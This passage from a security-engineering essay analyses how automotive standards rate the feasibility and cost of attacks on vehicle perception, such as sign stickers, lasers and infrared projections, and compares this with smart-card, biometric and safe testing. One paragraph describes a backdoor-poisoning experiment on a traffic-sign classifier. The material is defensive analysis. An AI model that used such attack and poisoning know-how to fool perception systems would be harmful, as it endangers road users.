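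Of the 20 points between the two totals, 13 come from elapsed time. The scale has no level between one month and six, so a laser project scores 18 (medium) if it takes four weeks and 31 (very low) if it takes five. Because the jump from 4 to 17 points is wider than the medium and low bands together (11 points), any attack that rates medium after a month of work rates very low if the work takes longer.

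The patch's score can jump in the same way. If the patch takes five weeks to develop, its total rises from 11 to 24 and its rating falls from high to low, one point short of very low. The extra week of work makes little difference to the attacker but makes the vehicle look much safer.

The duration of an attack matters a great deal, but the assessor usually has to guess it. Breier and Hou point out that it can't be determined from a design document, because it depends on how well the implementation resists. An assessor who gives a rating of very low is therefore claiming strong resistance, whether or not anyone has checked it. For perception, the assessor would have to know how long an expert needs to find a pattern that works on one particular production car.

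Published copies of the scale also differ on time. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* gives 10 points for up to six months, which would bring the laser total to 24 and its rating to low. *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, by Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, gives 4 points for six months, which would make the total 18 and the rating medium. It cites item I.7 of the standard instead of Annex G, which suggests that it is based on an earlier draft. The patch rates high on all three versions, but anyone who quotes a score for the laser should say which version they used.

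Röttgermann and colleagues, who assess suppliers against the standard, found that many use HEAVENS, a Swedish method that leaves out elapsed time and scores the other four factors from 0 to 3 each. Its creators do not regard elapsed time as a "first-order parameter". Under HEAVENS, the patch scores 3 points, which is rated high, and the laser scores 5, which is rated medium.

To compare the methods, Röttgermann and colleagues set the points for elapsed time at half the sum of the other four factors and ran all 256 combinations. The ratings matched in 189 cases, while HEAVENS rated feasibility one level higher in 55 and one level lower in 12. Some of this agreement results from the method itself, because they calculated the time from the same factors that HEAVENS uses. Their formula scores time too low for an attack that needs months of work but little else. It would give the laser 7 points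 for time instead of 17, for a total of 21.

### The attack-vector and CVSS approaches

The other two approaches in Annex G don't ask how long an attack takes. One uses only the attack vector, the route by which the attacker reaches the target. A network vector rates high, an adjacent one (a short-range link such as Bluetooth) medium, a local one low, and a physical one very low. The other borrows part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a scheme for grading software flaws, and calculates exploitability as

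$$E = 8.22 \cdot V \cdot C \cdot P \cdot U$$

where $V$ stands for the attack vector, $C$ for the complexity of the attack, $P$ for the privileges it needs and $U$ for whether a user has to take part. A result of 1.05 or less rates very low.

Breier and Hou show that a physical vector always gets the lowest rating. Its weight is 0.20, and the other three weights multiply to at most 0.556, so $E$ can't exceed 0.91. An attack that uses an open debug port to reach a key shared by the whole fleet therefore gets the same rating as an attack on a key inside an evaluated security chip. In their gateway computer example, all seven physical paths had risk values of 1 or 2. In their experience, companies often act only on values of 3 or more, so such a company would have left the open port alone.

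It is unclear whether a roadside sticker counts as a physical vector in CVSS, where the term describes an attacker who must touch or manipulate the vulnerable component. The sticker attacker touches only the road authority's sign and the laser attacker touches nothing, so read literally, neither attack has a physical vector. But the other categories describe computer networks and logged-in users, and none of them fits a camera looking at a street well. The closest is probably adjacent, because the attacker has to be near the target but doesn't have to touch it.

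If the assessor classes the sticker as adjacent rather than physical, the attack-vector approach rates it medium instead of very low. The CVSS attack-vector weight rises from 0.20 to 0.62, so an attack of high complexity that needs no privileges or user action scores 1.62 instead of 0.52, well above the ceiling for very low. An assessor who chooses "physical" because a paper's title contains "physical attack" would give every attack in this field the lowest rating.

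Breier and Hou write that sensor spoofing needs its own interpretation of feasibility, but they do not provide one. Until someone does, a developer should not use either approach to support a cost claim about perception. Both mainly grade the attacker's route into a computer, which is a poor measure of the effort needed to deceive a camera.

### How far raters agree

The attack-potential approach avoids the cap but depends on the judgement of whoever picks the levels. In *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment*, Greiner, Massierer and colleagues (2022) describe their first months of applying the standard at a large parts supplier, and list the difficulty of producing realistic and consistent feasibility ratings among its limitations. According to Breier and Hou's summary, Greiner and colleagues found that the approach often gave unrealistic results and that analysts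 interpreted the window of opportunity very differently.

The same patch can be rated high, medium or low depending on how the rater judges the window of opportunity. The other four factors add up to 10 points. One rater might call the window unlimited, because the sign stands in public day and night, and another might call it easy, because putting up a sticker takes minutes. Either choice gives a high rating. A third might choose moderate, because a passer-by could notice the patch and remove it, which brings the total to 14 and the rating to medium. A fourth might choose difficult, because the attacker needs a car of the right model to pass in the right light, which brings the total to 20 and the rating to low.

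*SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) reviews 42 security papers on cameras. Because the papers made such different assumptions about the attacker, the review rates their attacks with the standard. It defines the window of opportunity as the attacker's distance from the victim. This definition works for a laser, but the maker of a patch may be far away when it takes effect, so the distance could be almost anything.

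*WOLVES* (Kamtam, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated traffic instead of opinion to estimate the chance of a successful attack. It models one attacker and one target with a Bluetooth connection on two UK motorways. Someone could do the same for a patch by simulating how often cars of the affected model approach the sign, at what speeds and in what light. The resulting probability would still have to be converted to one of the scale's four levels.

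Raters disagree outside the car industry too. *Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis* (2013) compared how 39 security experts ranked the same attack routes. Individual rankings varied, and some of the seven groups of experts agreed much better than others. Averaging over many experts gave a steadier ranking. A TARA for one component rarely has 39 raters. Benyahya, Collen and colleagues (2025) write in *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles* that existing methods do not report how much confidence a reader should place in the experts' judgement.

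Raters can agree closely if they get enough guidance. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment protocol for AI agents, had eight people from universities and industry score 25 threats after working through two practice examples. The questionnaire fixed the system architecture for each threat. Pairs of raters chose the same severity band 92.3% of the time. This figure includes agreement by chance, which can be large if most threats fall into one band, and the raters used a different scale. Still, the procedure would be easy to copy. A developer could fix the junction, the car model and the meaning of each level, have several people score the attack separately, and publish the spread along with the average.

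DefenseWeaver, the tool in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025), automatically scores each attack method on the five factors and finds the most feasible path through a tree of possible attacks. Automation may reduce the differences between analysts' scores, but a program could still be consistently wrong, for example if it rated the window of opportunity as easy for every attack.

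### What the total leaves out

Even when raters agree on every level, the total can be misleading, because a low value on one factor can offset a high value on another. No factor except elapsed time is worth more than 11 points, so no other factor can by itself take an attack out of the high band. For example, an attack that a layman could carry out in a day with ordinary equipment and a strictly confidential document scores 11 and rates high, like the patch, but it is impossible for anyone without the document.

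The criminal group in the profile table can't use this attack, despite its high rating, because the group can obtain restricted information at most. The group can carry out the laser attack, which scores 31 and is rated very low, because it has six months, a hired expert, specialised equipment and repeated access to the roadside.

The scale also has no factor for money, so price affects the score only through the equipment levels, which are broad. Breier and Hou rate the devices for two kinds of attack on chips as specialised, although devices for one kind start at tens of dollars and devices for the other at a few hundred. The laser set-up that Chakraborty and Chen priced at about $10,000 gets the same 4 points.

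The total also doesn't show how often an attack works. The stickers that Wang and colleagues tested fooled one car model out of four, and an assessor could give the same score for all four. Breier and Hou count poor repeatability as extra elapsed time, which makes sense when an attacker can keep trying on a part in a laboratory. But a patch that works on 5% of passes takes no more of its maker's time once it is up. Benyahya and colleagues describe a proposal to add a separate robustness factor for perception systems, but think it complicates the calculation.

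Finally, the points do not distinguish between an attack on one car and an attack on thousands. Breier and Hou deal with this outside the score by calling an attack's leverage "extended" if, among other things, the attack exploits something that all units share or enables attacks on other units without physical access. A patch that fools every car in a series would probably have extended leverage, although their method was made for electronic components.

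### An attempt to measure effort directly

Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, tried to measure effort instead of estimating it. They trained a neural network to classify German traffic signs and attacked it with a backdoor, here a pattern added to training images so that the trained network gives a chosen label to any sign carrying it. They poisoned half of the training images and used an undefended network to find the greatest damage and the least effort. On the poisoned data, accuracy fell from 94% to 6%.

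They recorded the effort in four quantities:

- The attack took 21 steps, of which 10 described what the attacker needs to know, 6 what he has to do to reach his goal, and 5 how he forces a specific label.
- Training the network and running the attack took 1,037.23 seconds, or about 17 minutes.
- The attack used 9% of the processor.
- It used 8,137.81 megabytes of memory on a consumer graphics card.

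Schröder and Breier concluded that they could not combine these values into one figure for effort, because steps, seconds, percentages and megabytes have no common unit. They also had no comparable data from other attacks, so they could not tell whether 21 steps was many or few. Steps also differ in how much work they take, since choosing a pattern and training a substitute classifier may each count as one.

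The experiment measured what the computer could record, and most of those values were small. None of the four values covers the work an outsider would need to do to gain access to half of a manufacturer's training images and alter them, which is probably the hardest part. Roadside attacks have a similar problem, because computing a patch takes few resources, while the expert's time and the tests on a real car are hard to log. The paper defines the damage score as the sum of the inverted accuracy measures and reports 4.62, but the four measures it lists add up to 3.89 by that rule.

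*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) produces a single risk score for each attack. The owner of a system fills in a questionnaire for one threat actor at a time, such as an employee, a customer or an outsider, with answers between 0 and 1. Software combines these answers with the conditions that each type of attack requires and with success rates from a dataset of published experiments, then ranks the attacks by risk. The paper reports that the results agreed well with those of experts in tests on six applications. Scoring each threat actor separately and using success rates each fix a weakness of the ISO/SAE scale. The score helps an owner decide which attack to deal with first, but it has no unit, so it can't be compared with an adversary's budget.

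Breier returned to the ISO/SAE factors in his 2026 paper with Hou, but they also compare attacks without adding points. One path dominates another if it can cause at least the same harm and needs no more of any factor. The patch needs no more of any of the five factors than the laser does. If both caused the same harm, the laser would not matter until the developer had dealt with the patch. But they cause different hazards, a missed stop sign and a collision with an unseen obstacle, so an assessor has to consider both.

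### Points, dollars or separate limits

The same factor-by-factor comparison works between an attack and an adversary. Let $v_i(a)$ be the level of factor $i$ that attack $a$ needs, and $b_i$ the highest level that the adversary can supply. The attack is within the adversary budget if

$$v_i(a) \le b_i \quad \text{for every factor } i$$

The strict form of the cost claim is that no working attack passes this test. Ease in one respect can't offset a shortfall in another, so an attack that needs a document the adversary lacks fails the test, however simple the rest of it is. The developer can also add limits that Annex G lacks, such as money or tolerance of being caught, without deciding how many points they are worth.

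Separate limits have a weakness too, because adversaries can trade one resource for another. If six people can share the laser project, it may take one month instead of six. The time score then falls from 17 points to 4 and the total from 31 to 18, although the group pays for the same amount of work. A profile that limits the criminals to one month would wrongly rule out the attack if its author had assumed only one expert. The limits therefore have to reflect what the adversary could buy, including hired skill.

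Such exchanges are easier to handle in dollars. Suppose an expert's time costs $12,000 a month. The first patch costs $12,000 in labour plus perhaps $50 for printing, and the first laser attack costs $72,000 in labour plus $10,000 for equipment. The criminal group, with $100,000, can afford either attack. At $16,000 a month, the laser attack would cost $106,000, more than the group has, even though the vehicle is the same. A skilled hobbyist who doesn't charge for his time would pay $50 for the patch and $10,000 for the laser.

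Dollar figures can also be added along an attack path, but expertise points can't, because one person may be able to carry out two steps that each need an expert. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (Unger, Arzoglou et al., 2023) describes a type of attack tree that uses cost and success probability together to find the cheapest and most probable attack, which is close to what the cost claim requires. Access and secrets are hard to price. A confidential document may be for sale by one employee and unobtainable a month later, and there is no market where an assessor could look up the price.

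A developer who has to follow ISO/SAE 21434 will need the points anyway, and they help sort a long list of attack paths. Separate limits are a better basis for the cost claim, with dollars for the parts of an attack that money can buy. The laser's score changed from very low to medium with a different copy of the time table, while the profile shows directly whether an adversary has six months, an expert and $10,000 of equipment.

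## Setting the threshold

Comparing an attack with an adversary profile shows who could carry it out, but not which adversaries a vehicle must withstand. Carmakers have mostly decided that in private. According to *The New Era for Automotive Cybersecurity* (2026), companies often based their security concepts on past incidents and their own risk tolerance. ISO/SAE 21434 offers a method that outsiders can follow, which starts from the harm an attack could cause.

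### From the harm to a required rating

The assessor rates the worst harm on four levels. For injuries, "severe" means people might not survive, "major" means serious injuries they would probably survive, "moderate" means lighter injuries, and "negligible" means no injuries. The example matrix in Annex H of the standard combines this impact rating with the attack feasibility rating to give the risk value. The last column below assumes that the company treats every risk with a value of 3 or more, as many do.

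| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High | Highest acceptable feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Very low (25 points or more) |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Low (20 or more) |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Medium (14 or more) |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | High (no minimum) |

A vehicle that runs a stop sign can kill someone, so every attack that causes this must score at least 25 points. The patch scored 11, which gives a risk value of 5. If developing it took more than a month, it would score 24, but that would only lower the risk value to 3, which is still too high.

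The developer can also reduce the harm. Krzeszewski (2024), a co-convener of the working group behind the standard, notes in the slides *Updates on Activities in PWI 8475 CAL/TAF PAS* that a countermeasure may lower the impact as well as the feasibility. If the vehicle approached every mapped junction so slowly that a collision would cause at most moderate injuries, 14 points would be enough. A company that wanted a risk value of 1 would need a measure like this, because the matrix assigns severe harm a value of at least 2 however difficult the attack is.

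### Adding the adversary

Nothing in the matrix refers to a particular adversary. A developer can bring one in by adding up the most points that the adversary can supply on each factor. If an attack needs more points in total than that, it must exceed at least one of the adversary's limits:

$$\sum_i v_i(a) > \sum_i b_i \quad\Rightarrow\quad v_i(a) > b_i \ \text{ for at least one factor } i$$

The prankster from the profile table can supply 2 points, 1 for a week of time and 1 for easy access to the roadside. The criminal group can supply 34: 17 for six months, 6 for a hired expert, 3 for restricted knowledge, 4 for moderate access and 4 for specialised equipment. The state can supply 57, the top of the scale, so no threshold would rule it out.

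A threshold of 25 points therefore stops the prankster from developing an attack himself, but not the criminal group. Only a threshold of 35 would guarantee stopping the group, and the scale has no band above "very low", which starts at 25. The laser attack, at 31 points, meets the matrix's strictest requirement even though it is within the group's reach. A developer who claims that a system withstands this group has to name the attacker profile and its limits next to the rating.

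The 35-point rule is also stricter than necessary, because a group that lacks one required resource may be unable to carry out an attack that scores below 35. The factor-by-factor comparison should therefore decide those cases.

### Targeted attack feasibility and its status

ISO/SAE PAS 8475 would give carmakers a short way to tell suppliers what rating they require. Its targeted attack feasibility (TAF) has three levels. Krzeszewski's slides equate TAF 1 with medium feasibility, TAF 2 with low and TAF 3 with very low, and assign a TAF to each threat the company has decided to reduce. For the stop sign, the threat "a roadside attack makes the vehicle enter the junction without stopping" would require TAF 3.

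In an example from Lightman's *Overview of PAS 8475*, a customer orders a component that will sit behind a secure gateway. The customer specifies TAF 1 for the component's communication path without disclosing the rest of the vehicle's design to the supplier. The supplier can then choose its own controls.

This arrangement would work less well for a camera. Whether a hidden sign leads to a missed stop depends on the map, the other sensors and the vehicle's speed, which the camera supplier may know nothing about. The supplier could show how often its detector misses a doctored sign, but only the carmaker could show that the vehicle reaches TAF 3.

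The same document covers cybersecurity assurance levels (CAL), which describe how thoroughly a company does its security work, whereas TAF describes how strong the result should be. A high TAF can be paired with a low CAL, and physical attacks are a likely case. In the CAL example of the 2021 standard, a physical attack with severe impact gets only the second-lowest of four levels, as Breier and Hou point out. A developer who classed a sticker as a physical attack could then set a demanding target but do little to check that the system meets it. The new draft has three levels, and Wooderson (2025), in *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives*, proposes tying them to the independence of the assessor. At the highest level, the assessor would have to come from outside the department that did the work.

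PAS 8475 is a publicly available specification (PAS), a temporary document valid for three years and renewable once. It has taken longer than planned. In December 2024, Krzeszewski expected publication in October 2025. A year later, Wooderson (2025), in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, expected it in early 2026. The German standards institute (DIN) lists a draft dated July 2026 in its catalogue entry, *Road vehicles* (2026), and Breier and Hou (2026) describe PAS 8475 as "under publication".

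Lightman, who co-chairs the project group, calls TAF "informative only", and Wooderson's update places it in an informative annex outside ISO/SAE 21434. A company can therefore meet the standard without setting a TAF, and publishing the PAS alone would not change that. Krzeszewski expected work on the standard's second edition, which will draw on the TAF project, to start in 2026 and last at least three years.

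Krzeszewski writes that two questions led to TAF, how to specify a countermeasure's strength and how to know whether that strength is sufficient. TAF addresses the first. For the second, Breier and Hou propose a rule for attacks on a car's electronics. If the harm is major or severe and the attack exploits something that all units share, the supplier must show test results from hardware like that in production. Until then, the assessor rates the attack as if the design offered no special resistance, even if the supplier has described its countermeasures. Breier and Hou wrote the rule for chips and exclude sensor spoofing, but a carmaker could reasonably apply it to a perception model used in every car of a series.

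### Smart cards and payment terminals

Other industries have tested products against an attacker's effort for decades. The most formal case is smart cards, where a manufacturer submits a chip to an accredited laboratory that tries to break it under the Common Criteria. The current edition of the assurance requirements is ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Evaluation criteria for IT security* (2026). European certification bodies have agreed on a points table for rating the attacks, which they publish in the Joint Interpretation Library as *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024).

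The table uses factors like those in ISO/SAE 21434 but adds a score for developing an attack to a score for repeating it, so its totals are not comparable with a carmaker's. Chips for bank cards and passports usually have to reach the top band, which requires every successful attack the laboratory finds to score at least 31. Under a similar payment card industry rule for terminals, planting a PIN-stealing bug in a PIN entry device must score at least 26, including at least 13 for carrying out an attack that someone has already worked out.

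A laboratory can test these scores because it gets the design documents and many identical samples of a chip that will not change after certification. Its staff also know the attacks other laboratories have used, and they log the time and equipment each one takes. They can easily recognise success, because an attack either gives them the secret key or does not.

Wooderson's slides on assurance levels list the usual objections to doing the same for cars. Independent evaluation is slow, expensive and hard to scale to the variety of automotive parts, and it requires manufacturers to disclose intellectual property. Its advantages are that accredited laboratories produce comparable results, countries can recognise each other's certificates, and companies along the supply chain can share the cost.

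Even this regime cannot establish a minimum attack cost. In 2017 Nemec, Sys and colleagues reported in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* that a widely used family of chips, including certified ones, generated RSA keys with a hidden regularity. They estimated that breaking a 1,024-bit key would cost about $80 in rented computing, and a 2,048-bit key about $40,000 at most. The certificates were accurate about the attacks the laboratories had tried, but this attack was not among them. Estonia had to update or block about 750,000 identity cards.

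### Fingerprints and faces

Fingerprint and face recognition is the closest precedent for vehicle perception, because it also relies on learned models that attackers try to fool with physical objects. An attacker presents a photograph, a silicone finger or a mask to a sensor, and the software must distinguish it from a living person.

ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing this, sorts spoofs into species, meaning spoofs that someone makes by the same method from the same kind of material. For each species $s$ the laboratory calculates

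$$\mathrm{APCER}_s = \frac{\text{spoofs of species } s \text{ that the system takes for genuine}}{\text{presentations of species } s}$$

APCER stands for attack presentation classification error rate. To describe how well a system resists attackers of a given strength, the laboratory reports the highest rate among the species available to them. If ten species never work and an eleventh works 40% of the time, the result is 40%, although the average is below 4%. The cost claim uses a minimum for the same reason.

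The standard also measures how often the system rejects genuine users, since a phone that refused everybody would resist every spoof. A vehicle test needs a similar measurement, such as how often the car stops unnecessarily, since a car that stopped at every junction, with or without a sign, would be immune to sticker attacks but would disrupt traffic.

ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets no pass mark, so others have added their own. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes logins without passwords, divides spoofs into levels. A level A spoof takes a layman up to a day with ordinary equipment and an easily found source, such as a photo from social media. Level B allows up to a week, more skill and better source material. Level C covers longer work by experts, and FIDO's certification does not require resistance to it. The first version of the programme, in 2018, tested six types of level A spoof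 and eight of level B, and allowed each type to succeed in at most 20% of attempts. The US laboratory iBeta also limits the price. Its first level allows about $30 and eight hours for a spoof, and its second about $300 and two to four days.

These limits are adversary budgets, and testers make real spoofs within them. A product that passes has withstood the listed methods within those limits of money and time. The test's weak point is the list, which can omit attacks that work. Samsung's Galaxy S10 phone had a FIDO-certified under-screen fingerprint reader. Months after the phone's launch in 2019, a British owner found that her husband's thumb unlocked it when a £2.70 gel protector covered the screen. The protector was not a copy of anyone's finger, so a list of fake fingers would not have included it. Samsung fixed the fault with a software update.

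Repeated attempts also matter more on the road than on a phone. At FIDO's original limit of 20% per attempt, a thief with five independent tries before the phone locked would get in 67% of the time. An attacker who puts a sticker on a stop sign isn't locked out after a few failures, and gets another attempt with each passing car.

The laboratories use much larger samples than vehicle researchers do. If a spoof fails every time in 150 independent presentations, its true success rate is below about 2% at 95% confidence. Three failed drives past a sign, as in the tests by Wang and colleagues, are consistent with a rate as high as 63%. A carmaker could match the laboratories' sample size with 150 passes at a test track, which might take a few days.

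### Safes

Safe testers measure resistance most directly. Under UL 687, the US standard for burglary-resistant safes, technicians attack a safe with a specified set of tools. A TL-15 safe must resist hand tools, drills and similar equipment for 15 minutes. A TL-30 safe must resist those tools plus power saws and cutting wheels for 30 minutes. Only time spent working on the safe counts, not rests or tool changes. The attack succeeds if the technicians open the door or cut a hole of six square inches through it.

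The European standard EN 1143-1 calculates a resistance value from the time and the tools:

$$V = \sum_j c_j t_j + \sum_j b_j$$

where $t_j$ is the number of minutes that the testers work with tool $j$, $c_j$ is a coefficient for how powerful the tool is, and $b_j$ is a fixed value for bringing it at all. Suppose the quickest attack takes six minutes with a tool whose coefficient is 10 and fixed value is 15. The safe then scores 75 resistance units. Grade II requires 80 units for complete access, so this safe would miss it. The testers study the drawings beforehand, and the lowest score from their attacks counts.

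The coefficients play the same role as the points in an attack-potential table. A committee chose them, and another committee could have chosen different values. Two laboratories can still compare safes because they use the same tools and coefficients. The ratings apply only to the attacks in the test, so a TL-30 rating does not cover a cutting torch.

### Which conditions a vehicle meets

| | Smart card | Fingerprint or face | Safe | Vehicle on a public road |
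|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed target | One chip design | One sensor and software version | One model | One software version, in changing light, weather and traffic |
| Known tools | Catalogue of attacks | Spoof types by level | Listed tools | Published attacks, no agreed list |
| Trained testers | Accredited laboratories | Accredited laboratories | Test-house technicians | Mostly research teams |
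| Clock | Logged weeks | Limit on making each spoof | Stopwatch | Possible, but results depend on the team |
| Success | Secret read out | Spoof accepted | Door open or hole cut | Junction entered without stopping |

A vehicle can fully meet the last condition. A test track can have a marked stop line, and an observer can see whether the car stopped.

The target can be partly fixed. The developer can keep the software unchanged during a test and retest after each update, but the laboratory cannot fix the conditions on the road. It could, for example, test in dry daylight, low sun and rain, each at three speeds, and would then know the resistance under nine sets of conditions. An attacker can wait for conditions the laboratory did not test, whereas a burglar gains nothing by waiting for better light.

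A test could also usefully list the tools an attacker may use, such as printed patches up to a given size and light sources up to a given power. The test would be only as good as the list, as the Galaxy's screen protector and the mirrors that deceived LiDAR both show. Listing tools works better for safes because toolmakers have long understood how steel yields to cutting, heat and force, while nobody has a similar account of everything that can make a neural network overlook a sign.

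Time is the hardest part of the threshold to set. A timed test of a safe covers most of what a burglary would require, because a burglar does much of his work at the safe. But someone attacking a road sign works for weeks at home and spends only minutes at the junction. A laboratory could give a team one car, ordinary equipment and a month to develop a patch, and pass the vehicle if they failed. Another team with a better idea might then succeed in a week. Trained testers exist, but most are researchers who choose their own methods and conditions, so the results of two groups are hard to compare.

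A repeatable vehicle test could therefore resemble the biometric levels, with a stated list of attacks, a budget for each and a maximum success rate. Passing it would establish resistance only to those attacks within those budgets. Safe and smart-card tests have the same limit, but their testers have longer experience with targets that change less.

### Removing the sign instead

A threshold can also be higher than necessary. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or cover it. Wind brings signs down too, so an automated vehicle has to cope with missing signs anyway. If an attacker can cause the same harm for $20 by removing the sign with a spanner, a developer seems to gain little by proving that a patch costs $20,000.

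Under Breier and Hou's path dominance, a harder attack path cannot raise the risk rating as long as an easier one leads to the same harm. If a thief can read a key through an open debug port, he has no need to recover it by measuring the chip's power consumption. But the manufacturer can close the port, and the power measurement may then be the easiest path left. Breier and Hou call this dominance remediable, one of two cases they distinguish, and it only helps the developer decide what to fix first.

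Dominance is inherent when no control within the product can remove the easier path. For example, the design of a car's internal network allows flooding that silences a control unit, so someone who can already flood the network has no reason to use a fault attack that only restarts the unit. Only inherent dominance excuses the developer from dealing with the harder attack, and "only if the consequences are the same".

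A developer who stores the positions of stop signs in a map can make the vehicle stop even where a sign has been removed. By Breier and Hou's definition, the dominance of sign removal is therefore remediable rather than inherent, even though the road authority owns the sign. Once the vehicle has the map, stealing the sign no longer works, and the developer has to consider the remaining attacks. These include a patch that makes the software classify the stop sign as a speed limit sign, if the software gives detected signs priority over the map.

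Without a map, the argument depends on how similar the two attacks are. Hiding the sign has the same immediate consequence as removing it, since the vehicle does not see a stop sign and may drive on. Removal is more harmful because human drivers miss the sign as well. In Florida in 1996, three teenagers died at a junction where the stop sign was down. Three people who had been stealing signs were convicted of manslaughter, but an appeal court later overturned the verdicts.

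The attacks differ more in how long they last. Neighbours notice a missing stop sign and report it, whereas an odd sticker may stay up for months. Suppose 20 cars of the affected model pass each day. If the authority replaces a stolen sign after one day, 20 of those cars have missed the stop. A sticker that works on only 5% of passes but stays up for 60 days causes 60 missed stops, three times as many for that model, and the attacker runs less risk of being caught.

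The attacks also differ in whom they affect. A stolen sign affects everyone who drives past, so it is no use to a criminal group waiting for one lorry. A patch may affect a single car model, and a laser a single vehicle. After a crash at a bare pole, the police look for a thief, so an attacker who wants the car to be blamed cannot achieve that by stealing the sign. If the sign is there and looks normal, the police may blame the car, and the manufacturer may have to take the whole fleet off the road.

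The laser attack on LiDAR may have no cheap substitute. An attacker could put an obstacle on the road by ordinary means, but a vehicle with working perception would detect it and brake, which the laser is meant to prevent.

Breier and Hou compare paths on harm and on the five attack-potential factors, none of which covers the risk of being caught or the choice of victim. For roadside attacks, a developer should compare these too. An easier attack would then lower the threshold only if it also carried no more risk of being caught, lasted as long and reached the same vehicles. Covering a sign with a bag probably meets this standard when compared with a large, conspicuous poster that hides the same sign, but it does not meet it when compared with a small sticker that drivers overlook.

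### Budget or expected gain

All the thresholds so far assume what an adversary has. A developer could instead ask what an attack is worth to him. An attacker who is only after money will go ahead if

$$C < pG - qL$$

where $C$ is the cost of the attack, $p$ the probability that it succeeds, $G$ the gain, $q$ the probability of being caught and $L$ the loss if that happens. The vehicle is safe from him if the cost exceeds the right-hand side.

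Insurers set requirements for safes this way. British insurers commonly cover about £10,000 in cash overnight in a Grade I safe and £100,000 in a Grade V safe, so the required resistance rises with what a burglar could take, and insurers don't have to estimate how much money the burglar has.

Suppose the criminal group wants to stop a lorry whose load is worth $150,000. If the robbery succeeds 30% of the time, the expected gain is $45,000. A 10% chance of being caught, which the group counts as a $200,000 loss, subtracts $20,000 and leaves $25,000. At the prices used earlier, developing the laser attack costs $82,000, so robbing one lorry would not recover the cost. However, the group's $100,000 budget would cover the attack, so a developer who set the threshold by budget would have to reject the vehicle.

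The two methods agree once the group plans to rob four lorries, because the expected return is then $100,000 and most of the $82,000 is a one-time expense. A threshold based on gain therefore depends on how many vehicles one attack can reach, just as the price of a shared cryptographic calculation does.

The larger problem is that $G$ measures the attacker's gain, while the risk matrix measures the harm to victims. With a safe, the two are nearly equal, because the burglar gains what the owner loses. The prankster gains only a video but may kill a family, so a threshold based on his gain would be a few dollars for the most severe harm in the matrix. $G$ has no sensible value for an attacker who wants to hurt someone or discredit a manufacturer.

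For vehicles, the adversary budget is the better basis for the threshold, and the expected gain is useful for checking the budget assumed for a criminal group. Such a group can borrow money or take on partners if a job pays well enough, so its assumed budget should be at least what it could expect to earn. If the group could rob 40 lorries with the same equipment before anyone stopped it, the expected return would be $1 million, and a developer who had assumed a budget of $100,000 would need to explain why the group would not raise more.

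## Measuring what demonstrated attacks cost

To compare known attacks with a cost threshold, an assessor needs the cost of each attack in the same terms as the threshold. The costs in research papers usually cover only the equipment, which can be the smallest part of what an attacker spends. A usable figure also includes labour, access to a car for testing, roadside preparation and failed attempts.

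### What belongs in a price

If an attacker wants to cause a hazard $N$ times, his total cost is roughly

$$C(N) = K + N \cdot \frac{c}{p}$$

The attacker pays $K$ once, for equipment, development time and a car to test on, and $c$ for every attempt, including materials, hired equipment and preparation at the site. If each attempt causes the hazard with probability $p$, he needs $1/p$ attempts on average for each success. Over $N$ successes, the average cost per success is $K/N + c/p$, which has the same form as the cost of attacking many connections that share one prime number.

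Equipment can belong to either $K$ or $c$, depending on whether the attacker buys or hires it. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a car with a digital screen on its back drives ahead of the victim and leads it off its route. Suppose such a car costs $40,000 to buy and $400 a day to hire. An adversary with $5,000 can't buy it but can hire it for 12 days, so an assessor who counted only the purchase price would wrongly rule the attack out.

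Labour often costs more than cheap equipment. An expert paid $12,000 a month, the rate assumed earlier, costs about $75 an hour. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues report an attack on road signs that needs less than $50 of equipment and about four minutes of computing for each pattern. The equipment costs less than one hour of the expert's time, and inventing the method took far longer.

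Access means having a car of the right model long enough to find out what works. Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four production cars and spent more than two hours on each, driving past every sign three times. They estimated that 30 drives past each sign would take at least ten hours, and at their actual pace it would take more than 20. The light would change in that time, so they stopped at three. An attacker can manage with fewer drives than a researcher because he needs only one design that works on one car.

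Preparing an attack on site costs little but exposes the attacker. Zimmer and colleagues report a set-up time of about 50 seconds for their attack, compared with five minutes and 30 minutes for two earlier infrared methods. At $75 an hour, the set-ups cost roughly $1, $6 and $38. An attacker who fears being caught would worry more about spending half an hour beside a road sign than about the $38.

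### Prices in the literature

The same paper, which Zimmer and colleagues presented in February 2026, has the most detailed price comparison. People can't see infrared light, but many vehicle cameras detect it, so an attacker can use it to change a camera's image without the driver noticing. The paper puts the price of an infrared projector at tens of thousands of dollars and that of an infrared laser set-up at thousands. Zimmer and colleagues instead used a lamp and a printed film, and each further film cost about ten cents. The cheapest of these set-ups costs at least 200 times less than the projector.

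The low price applies only in weak light. The outdoor tests were done at about 1,000 lux, roughly the brightness of a heavily overcast day. In simulations with German signs, the attack turned a stop sign into a speed limit in 76% of cases at 10 lux, 15% at 4,000 lux and 1% at 5,000 lux. With American signs, the rate fell from 98% at 10 lux to 26% at 5,000 lux. Wang and colleagues tested their stickers on sunny afternoons at 25,000 to 30,000 lux. A stronger lamp would let the attack work in brighter light, but Zimmer and colleagues needed one even to get from 300 lux to about 1,100. An attack that costs under $50 at dusk may therefore cost much more at noon. An assessor should record the light, speed and distance along with the price.

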